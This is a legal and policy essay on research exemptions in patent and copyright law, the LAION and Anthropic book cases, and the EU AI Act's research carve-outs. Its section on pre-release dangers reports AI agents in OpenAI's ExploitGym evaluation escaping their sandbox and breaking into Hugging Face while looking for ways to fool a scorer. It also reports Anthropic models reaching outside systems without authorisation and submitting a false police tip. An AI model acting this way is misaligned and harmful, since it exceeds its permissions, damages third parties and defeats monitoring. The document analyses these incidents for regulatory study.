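People who think companies exploited the American exemption can point to how far courts have extended it. Congress was responding to a dispute about a generic sleeping pill, and forty years later courts applied the same sentence to a salesperson's bag of heart valves. Each decision built on the one before and gave less weight to the word "solely". *Fed. Circ. Dissent Raises Alarm Over IP Safe Harbor Use* (Kass, 2024) reports that the dissenting judge in Edwards warned the ruling would "create future mischief".

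The record mostly supports the view that courts applied the exemption as Congress enacted it. Congress wrote "patented invention" when it could have written "patented drug", and it gave device makers the matching patent extension. When it amended the exemption in 1994 to add imports and offers for sale, it did not overturn the earlier ruling on devices. This is fairly weak evidence, because legislatures leave many rulings in place without approving of them. Companies that sought broader protection often lost, including the instrument maker in 2008, the company testing its commercial batches in 2015, and Hospira in 2019. Merck is the hardest case to fit, because nothing in the bargain obviously required protection for early research on new drugs, though the Court could still rely on the words "reasonably related".

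Courts could correct the exemption's boundary partly because patent owners kept suing. Drug companies watch their competitors closely, and losing a year of sales can cost them far more than a lawsuit. An AI safety rule would protect the public, who have no comparable way to find out what a developer is testing.

The exemption's most useful feature for safety law is that it rewards work meant to inform a regulator, but after Merck a company can qualify without ever submitting anything. This is tolerable in patent law because the exemption removes only the patent owner's right to object. The FDA's own rules still apply, so a company needs the agency's clearance before it gives an experimental drug to people. An AI research exemption would remove the safety duty itself. If it borrowed the words "reasonably related", a developer could train a model to attack power grids, justify this by saying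 that a regulator might one day want to know how well it performed, and keep the results to itself. A legislature that wanted the benefit of the American model would have to require the developer to give the regulator the information.

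## Copyright exemptions for research and the passage of data into commercial AI

Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying a work. A computer has to copy a picture or an article, at least briefly, to analyse it, so a developer who trains an AI model on other people's work needs permission or an exemption. Many countries exempt some research, and universities and non-profit groups compiled some of the best-known datasets behind commercial AI. Copyright disputes have therefore dealt with who may claim a research exemption and what happens when a company builds a product from work that somebody else did under one, questions that rarely come up in patent cases.

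### A chemical engineer's photocopies

American courts usually decide whether researchers may copy a work by applying the fair use defence. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. Justice Story, who created the experimental use defence in patent law in 1813, also laid the groundwork for fair use in an 1841 case about a biography that reprinted George Washington's letters.

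The oil company Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists. Its library subscribed to scientific journals, passed them round, and photocopied articles on request. The American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers sued. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides agreed to look at the files of one scientist picked at random, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering. His files held copies of eight articles from the Journal of Catalysis, which he had mostly put away for later reference.

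In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled two to one that the photocopying was not fair use. The majority accepted that Texaco profited only indirectly from the copies, and gave more weight to what they replaced than to the company's commercial aims. Chickering wanted his own set of articles to keep, which is what a subscription provides, and publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold companies licences to photocopy. Judge Jacobs, dissenting, thought this reasoning circular, because publishers lose licence fees only if the law makes companies buy licences. He also considered photocopying a normal part of research. Texaco later settled and took out a licence.

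This is a better way to judge a company laboratory than the one the Federal Circuit used against Duke University. The New York judges asked what the copying cost the owner, as in the second of Story's two versions of the patent defence, so a company's research could still qualify if it did not replace a sale. They left open whether the result would differ if Chickering had been a professor or an independent scientist, so the same photocopy might be lawful in a university and unlawful in a company.

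### Rules for text and data mining in Britain and the EU

European legislatures have written specific copyright exemptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. Since 2014, section 29A of the UK's copyright statute has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for such analysis, if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Because the exemption depends on purpose, a company scientist could in principle qualify, while a university team working on a product would not. In 2022 the government proposed extending the exemption to any purpose, including commercial AI, but dropped the plan the next year after protests from the creative industries.

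The EU has two exemptions. Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) uses a beneficiary test, covering only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, but lets copyright owners opt out, which they must do in machine-readable form for material on the internet.

| | UK section 29A | EU Article 3 | EU Article 4 |
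|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Anyone with lawful access | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | Anyone with lawful access |
| For what purpose | Non-commercial research only | Scientific research | Any |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | No | Yes |
| What may happen to the copies | No transfer without permission, and no other use | Secure storage for research, including checking results | Storage for as long as the mining requires |

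Legislators did not provide for payment to copyright owners under Article 3. According to one of the Directive's recitals, the harm to owners would be minimal because only bodies that carry out scientific research could use the exemption. That reasoning holds only if the research stays largely within those bodies.

The Directive tries to stop companies from using a research body as a front for their own copying. Under its *Title I General Provisions*, a research organisation is a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is research, or teaching that involves research. It must also work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company with "a decisive influence" over it can get preferential access to its results.

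The rule applies only if the same company both controls the institute and has preferential access to its results. If an institute publishes everything it produces, nobody has preferential access, so under the wording of the definition it does not matter who controls the institute. A recital in the Directive suggests a stricter reading, under which control that could lead to preferential access is enough. In the main case on the subject, there was so little evidence of control that no court had to choose between these readings.

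### Kneschke v. LAION

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for training AI. In the second half of 2021 it took an existing American list of web addresses and captions, downloaded the picture at each address, and used software to check whether the picture matched its caption. It discarded the mismatches and published the remaining addresses and captions, without the pictures, as LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion entries.

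The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of the downloads, a watermarked preview of one of his photographs. It came from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms of use prohibited "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. It found that LAION had copied the photograph but could rely on Germany's version of Article 3. The court held that compiling a dataset counted as research, even if it might not produce any knowledge by itself, because scientists could learn from the data later. It also found that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, and that it made no difference that companies used it.

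The judges also separated compiling a dataset from training a model on it and from using the model to make new pictures. Kneschke had argued that the whole process was meant to produce competing images. The court replied that nobody could have known in 2021 how well the training would work or what the model could make, so a general hope of eventually generating pictures could not determine whether compiling the dataset was lawful. This protects researchers from answering for every later use of their work. But if courts judge each step only by what was certain when it happened, they may never connect the research to the product it was leading to.

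The court doubted that Article 4 would have protected LAION, because the agency's ban on bots looked like a valid opt-out. So even a proper opt-out may not have been enough for Kneschke to win. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) quotes a Munich-based commentator who expected many photographers to find this troubling. The Decoder quotes LAION's lawyers, who welcomed the ruling as an important basis for the lawful use of public data in research.

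Kneschke also tried to show that companies had influence over LAION. One LAION co-founder was head of machine learning operations at an AI company, and another member was a research scientist there. The court did not think that two employees gave the company decisive influence, and Kneschke had not claimed that it received the dataset early. He also produced a 2021 online chat in which a LAION co-founder allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court left open whether this counted as preferential access, because nothing showed that the company in the chat had any control over LAION.

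German law requires the person who objects to prove both facts. Kneschke, an outsider, had only job titles and a chat log as evidence of who influenced a private association and what it had promised them. A regulator enforcing a similar rule in an AI safety law would need the power to demand contracts, funding agreements and records of who received a model and when.

The Hamburg appeal court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) upheld the result in December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), explains that LAION could rely on both exemptions. The judges accepted that the agency's opt-out could count as Kneschke's own, but decided that it was not machine-readable. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, they thought that software in 2021 could not interpret a ban written in ordinary language. The lower court had leaned towards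 treating such a ban as machine-readable. heise online's *AI Training* reported that Kneschke was not entitled to payment because the legislature had chosen not to require it.

The appeal court saw commercial use of the dataset as a natural result of publishing it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces a court notice summarising the reasoning that an open-source approach makes the results available to everyone, including commercial providers. The judges also treated the later use of the dataset to train AI as scientific research, according to Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2*. A company that trains a model still cannot use Article 3, because it is not a research organisation. But if training a model is research by definition, only the beneficiary test keeps companies from using the exemption.

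The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held a hearing on 3 September 2026. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, since it compared only one picture with one caption at a time, while LAION's lawyer called its work a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not any later training, according to AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026). He also said the judges would have to refer any open question about the Directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected them to do so. The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

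In a related case already before the EU court, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, gave his view in November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he concluded that Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, but not on plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. If they agree, a company will need a research body's help mainly for works whose owners have opted out.

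### How research datasets reached commercial products

LAION published the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022, with computing support from several companies, including the London start-up Stability AI. Researchers at LMU Munich, a public university, and the company Runway then trained an image generator called Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset, starting with about 2.3 billion pictures with English captions. Stability AI also supplied the computing power for this training. The company released the model in August 2022, sold access to it through a paid service, and announced in October that it had raised $101 million from investors. LAION had recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it for finished products, but the advice was not binding.

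A serious fault in research data also passed into products. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then many developers had trained models on the original, and withdrawing the dataset did not change those models.

In 2014 Yahoo published a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos that users of its Flickr service had shared under open licences. Researchers at the University of Washington used it to build MegaFace, a set of face pictures for testing and training recognition software. The training part, described in a 2017 paper, had 4.7 million photographs of about 672,000 people. Samsung, Google and Intel helped fund the project. MegaFace's users had to agree to non-commercial research and educational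 use, but The New York Times reported in 2019 that dozens of companies had used the pictures, including Amazon, Tencent and the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime. The university withdrew MegaFace in 2020.

MegaFace fits the pattern less well than LAION because the photographers' licences already allowed copying, so the researchers depended much less on a copyright exemption, and the people in the pictures were mostly worried about privacy. But it does show that a promise of non-commercial use achieves little when nobody checks how the data is used after it is downloaded.

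### The charge of data laundering

In September 2022 the American writer and technologist Andy Baio named this pattern in his blog essay *AI Data Laundering*. He argued that technology companies avoid accountability by leaving data collection, and sometimes model training, to universities and non-profit groups. A court may well excuse copying by a non-profit researcher that it would not excuse in a company. A company can then pay for the research and sell a product based on the result.

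Baio wrote the essay just after Meta announced Make-A-Video, which generates short videos. Meta had trained it partly on WebVid, a dataset of 10.7 million clips that researchers at Oxford had compiled from previews on the stock footage site Shutterstock. Baio pointed out that the researchers had explicitly relied on the UK's copyright exceptions for non-commercial research. Section 29A prohibits researchers from giving their copies to anyone else, but the Oxford team published a list of links and captions, as LAION did. The ban on transfers does not cover such a list, although anyone with enough bandwidth can use it to recreate the whole collection.

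There are good replies to Baio. Companies may lawfully fund open research, and they do so in most fields. Academics and small developers also benefit from free datasets that they could not afford to compile, which is one reason the Hamburg courts were sympathetic to LAION. A company also does not inherit the researchers' exemption. When it downloads the pictures on LAION's list, it makes new copies and has to justify them itself. In the EU it would have to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs, including those that LAION was free to ignore.

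Getty Images and a group of artists filed separate copyright lawsuits against Stability AI in 2023. A California judge allowed the artists' main copyright claims to proceed in August 2024. In London, Getty abandoned its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected its argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. Stability AI had to defend its own conduct in both cases, which one would not expect if passing through research had really cleared the data of copyright claims.

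This reply is stronger for datasets than for models. A company that starts from a list of links has to copy the pictures again before training, so courts get a second chance to examine the copying. If a university has already trained the model, the company can take the finished weights without copying the pictures itself. The only remaining issue is whether the weights contain copies, and courts disagree about that. In a case about song lyrics, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of lyrics they had memorised. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court cited the first LAION ruling for the distinction between making a dataset, training on it and using the model, and decided that memorised text no longer served any data mining. The London court in Getty's case had earlier held that Stable Diffusion's weights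 did not contain copies.

Baio's charge also depends on Stability AI's intent, which is hard to establish. The company may have paid for LAION's computing to distance itself from the copying, or because it wanted everyone to have the dataset, and the public evidence fits both explanations. The examples do show that the arrangement works equally well with either motive.

### How American law handles the sequence

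The United States has no statutory equivalent of the EU's Article 3, so courts decide disputes about AI training case by case under fair use. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its report on copyright and AI. The report considers copying for non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model cannot reproduce parts of the works in its output. At the other end of the spectrum, it considers copying from pirate sites unlikely to be fair if the developer uses the copies to generate material that competes with the originals and a licence was reasonably available.

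The Office agreed that a court should identify each act of copying, but observed that compiling a dataset or training a model is "rarely the ultimate purpose", so the court should also consider the overall use. This is nearly the reverse of the Hamburg approach, in which the later product did not affect how the court judged the dataset. Under the Office's view, an American court could ask whether a non-profit group had compiled its data for research or to supply a particular company. The report does not bind judges, who have since disagreed on this point.

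Bartz v. Anthropic is the clearest example of a court dividing the sequence into steps. Three authors sued Anthropic over how it built a library of books. Early in 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books that an independent developer had compiled to help people outside the large companies train language models. Anthropic then downloaded more than seven million more copies from pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It trained its models on selections from this library and kept the rest.

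Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that these were separate uses that each needed their own justification. Training a model on books was fair use because the model learned from them to write something different. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because it only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, and Anthropic could not excuse it by pointing to later training, especially as it kept books it had decided not to train on. The order repeats a remark from the hearing: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose".

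The authors and Anthropic settled a few months later for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Because they settled, no appeal court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different approach in Kadrey v. Meta. He held that Meta's downloading of books from pirate libraries had to be considered together with its purpose, which was training. He ruled in Meta's favour on the training, largely because the authors had offered little evidence that it had harmed sales of their books. Considering the ultimate purpose could expose a research project that really existed to supply data for a product, but it can also excuse obtaining data improperly because the final use was acceptable.

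A German court has since had to apply these American rules. In July 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered the American music-generation company Suno to stop copying certain songs in the United States to train its models. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent thirty pages explaining fair use. They found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed download restrictions to take them from YouTube. As in Bartz, how the company obtained the material counted against it. The judges separately found that storing the songs in the model and reproducing them in its output infringed copyright.

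Alsup's method is the more useful of the two for a safety regulator. It does not require the regulator to decide what the whole project was for, and handling one stage properly does not excuse a company's conduct at the others. A developer that ran careful tests before release, for example, would still have to answer for leaving the weights unprotected during training.

### Placing the work in another body

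Dividing a project into steps does not help if an exempt organisation carries out the dangerous one. Suppose an AI safety law exempts universities and non-profit institutes from assessing a model's risks and protecting its weights. A company that wants a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems pays an institute to train one and lends it the computers. The institute then publishes the weights. The institute satisfies the beneficiary test, and an EU-style rule on decisive influence may not apply, because the company gets access to the weights at the same time as everyone else.

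A copyright owner in this position could at least look for a new act of copying. The safety regulator may have no equivalent, because the company never trains a model and so never takes on the duties that come with training. The reason for favouring universities is also weaker in AI safety than in copyright. A professor who photocopies an article costs the publisher less than an oil company that does the same, but a model that can break into computer systems is equally dangerous whoever trained it.

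A beneficiary test therefore needs a rule on commercial reuse, or a company can meet it by placing the work in another body. The rule could require any company that takes over an exempt model to do the missing risk assessment before using it, or limit how the institute may transfer the model. The first option is fairer to researchers, because LAION could not control what strangers did with its dataset, and an institute held responsible for every later product would probably stop publishing. But it would not cover other people who download the weights. If the model is dangerous enough for that to matter, somebody has to examine it before the institute publishes it.

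## Dangers that arise before an AI model is released

The loophole argument depends on the premise that a model can be seriously dangerous before its developer releases it. If that is false, a law that applies only after release misses very little, and it hardly matters whether a company calls its work research. Until recently, people defended the premise mainly by reasoning about how companies were likely to use their own models. There is now some direct evidence, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

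In all of these incidents, the models did something harmful that nobody had asked for, so concerns about stolen weights and misuse by insiders are still based mostly on reasoning rather than actual cases.

### How in-house use differs from release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of internal deployment published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers expected companies to run internal models with weaker safeguards than the models they sell. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want the best possible tool have a reason to do without them. A company also has less commercial reason to make a model reliable when no customer will see it fail.

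Kwon and Casper present the company's argument that it can accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance because its users are employees it knows, not anonymous strangers. This reasonably addresses the worry about misuse. It addresses the risk of a model causing harm by itself less well, because a trustworthy user may not notice in time.

Staff can also do more with the model than customers, who use it through an interface that limits and logs what they do. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other models. Stix and colleagues add that an internal model might have permission to change its own training or the systems that oversee it. These permissions make the model more useful but also increase the damage a mistake could do.

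Before a model is released, its developer may learn what it can do only by using it in-house, and so may discover a flaw when something breaks. After release, outsiders usually learn what the model can do from the tests its developer publishes with it.

Stix and colleagues called some of this speculative because in 2025 there was no public evidence of what permissions internal models had. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had already been monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents (models that carry out long programming tasks by themselves), so some in-house use is supervised. But OpenAI's trouble that summer came from tests that lacked this monitoring.

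### When a model helps to build its successor

Suppose a company's engineers ask an unreleased model to write the training code for the next one. They use the code, and they also record the model's mistakes to train its successor to do better. German patent courts would ask whether the engineers are experimenting on the model or merely working with it, but here they are doing both, often within the same hour.

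AI systems have quickly become better at research tasks. One benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

The best-known figure for work inside a company comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so the level depends on what they count as "leading" and may be too high. But a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise in six months. Anthropic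 also said it planned to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like this one.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. Globaia summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

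Anthropic's own risk report in August gave a slightly more cautious estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. This is compatible with the doubling METR described, which also had other causes.

Claude's 26 per cent means that a company can depend on a model for a large share of its work, though not that a quarter of the laboratory runs itself. A purpose test exempts all of that work, because the model is doing research in the ordinary sense of the word. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its models in-house affects what the public later gets and how soon.

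Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a model did much of the research, it could pass its goals on to its successors or gather computing power without anyone noticing. Anthropic's figures are not evidence that this has happened, but they show that people now do less of the work in which they might notice it. That makes it more important to know whether it could happen.

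### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI was running a dangerous-capability evaluation called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company ran many copies of its models as agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies.

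The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributed about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the prototype. Legal duties that begin at release would never have applied to it.

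The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also entered four accounts on other services and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems. A person who did this deliberately would normally be committing a crime.

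Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages, and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks that were probably impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden answers, but believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Their recorded reasoning suggests they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the effort could not have improved their results.

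OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test so that it could measure the most they could do. It made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters that block such work in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI could have run it and still taken its measurement, because monitoring a model does not stop it from showing what it can do. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models of this strength with access to tools.

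The company had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own model.

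Even an honest developer can report only what it knows, which limits any law that relies on developers to report what happens inside their laboratories. OpenAI could not have reported the intrusion on the day it began, because it did not know about it.

### What the outside reviewers could not examine

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment, and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI invited them back twice when they needed more data. This was much more access than AI companies usually give, and they praised it as a precedent.

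OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later part of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about how the agents had behaved. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company had investigated and responded properly. They could not run the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

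OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. The reviewers stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. One noted omission concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. The published account does not make clear whether staff had also relied on the prototype for everyday work, which would have made it a working tool as well as an experiment.

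The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to analyse most of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They spot-checked its work and did not catch it lying, but said they might have missed any lies.

The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in May or June, the question a safety regulator would most want answered. The attorneys general of California and Alabama have since begun their own investigations.

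### Anthropic, Meta and a government laboratory

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, in three cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of them was an internal research model, as in OpenAI's case. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

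Anthropic had found those cases by searching about 141,000 records. It later discovered that the search had missed some tests, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The scale of that search is reassuring, but a break-in had still gone unnoticed for about seven months in a company that keeps such detailed records.

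Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios, which gives no details.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This work would have been exempt under a beneficiary test that treated public laboratories as trustworthy.

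*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes milder incidents in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so this case is better evidence of careless testing than of the dangers of unreleased models.

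### Limited damage, disclosure and the purpose of testing

Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of these incidents. Hugging Face lost control of some servers and a limited amount of private data, and Anthropic described the impact of its October cases as minimal. These incidents are not proof that an unreleased model can cause a catastrophe.

The damage stayed small because Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intruders, who were looking for clues about a test and had little use for most of what they could reach, not because of OpenAI's precautions. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm. The reviewers' remit also did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some agents refused to join in and described the attack as unethical, which is mildly encouraging.

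OpenAI also ran a later version of the test with the instructions and software that accompany its models in ChatGPT. It found that these could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to break into the surrounding systems. This suggests that the same model can be much more dangerous in the laboratory than after release.

A second objection is that the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its models to the break-in, and Anthropic reported incidents that apparently nobody else had noticed. Both deserve credit for this. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and the blogger Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, suspects that OpenAI felt forced to come forward. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May,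 which the company had not disclosed.

The law may not have required any announcement of the Hugging Face incident. California officials said that it fell below the state's reporting threshold, and European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased prototype, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If the victim had not noticed the breach, the public would have learned of it only if OpenAI found it and chose to disclose it.

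The best objection is that evaluations are meant to find dangerous behaviour. A developer that never tested its models for hacking ability would have had no July incident to report, but it might have released something worse. A law that made such tests slow or legally risky could easily leave everyone less safe. This is a good reason to let developers run dangerous tests, and to let them reduce a model's refusals when they do, but it isn't a reason to run the tests without monitoring. OpenAI had meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, and another company discovered the results before it did.

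These cases support the premise that models can be dangerous before release, but none shows a company using a research label to avoid a duty. ExploitGym is a real benchmark, OpenAI was using it to decide what safeguards its models needed, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI kept the prototype in-house to escape a law. The cases also suggest that relabelling is the less urgent problem for lawmakers, because the work that harmed Hugging Face was genuine research. A regulator that could spot every false label would still have allowed it, as would a law that covered a company's everyday use of its models but exempted testing.

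## The European Union AI Act's two research exemptions

The EU AI Act may exempt the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

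A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, and cut paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, still contains the research exemptions.

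### A purpose test and a stage test

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and AI models, "including their output", if they are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...".

This purpose test is demanding because research must be the purpose both when the developer makes the system and when people use it. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that buys a company's lung cancer tool and uses it only for research. The university does not qualify, because the company built the tool to diagnose patients. The paper finds it unclear whether the exemption applies when developers change the purpose partway, for instance by starting a skin cancer detector for patients and finishing it as a research tool. The same uncertainty would apply to an AI company that trained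 a model for sale, decided it was too dangerous to sell, and kept it for research.

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption depends on the stage of the work, so a company that is openly building a product still qualifies until either of those events happens.

"Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to someone else or for the provider's "own use in the Union". A provider can therefore put a system into service by using it internally, before offering it to the public.

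Article 2(8) also has an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Such testing means temporarily trying a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and the Act has rules on consent and official approval for it. But the Act does not define "real world conditions". Meszaros and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that listens in a hospital room and sends the audio back to the laboratory without showing doctors anything. They think this could count as real-world testing, because the developer would be testing the system on the job it is meant to do. If the developer only wanted to check the hardware, the work might still be exempt.

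Researchers and companies have asked the Commission to clarify this. Interoperable Europe's *guidelines implementing ai act*, an official page from January 2026, lists the research exemptions among the subjects people wanted more detailed guidance on. The Commission does not seem to have published guidance specifically on the exemptions since then.

### Pistillo's argument that the Act covers in-house use

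A model is the trained network itself. A company turns it into a system by connecting it to other software, such as an interface or tools, and perhaps giving it permission to change files. Article 2(1)(a) treats the two differently, applying the Act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" and to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendment left this wording unchanged.

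The version of Pistillo's analysis dated May 2026 starts with systems. Because "putting into service" includes a company's own use, a company that gives its staff in the EU an internal coding agent has put a system into service, whether the company is European or American. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system, and to providers elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. So a Californian company might come under the Act by running an automated researcher in California and sending the results to colleagues in Dublin.

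This part of the argument is persuasive, but it has little practical effect by itself, because the Act's duties for systems depend mostly on what people use them for. A system that screens job applicants is subject to demanding duties (from December 2027, after the postponement), while a coding assistant is usually subject to almost none. The duties that matter most for a frontier developer, such as assessing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to providers of general-purpose models. A company could therefore concede that its coding agent is a system in service and still deny that it has any of these duties.

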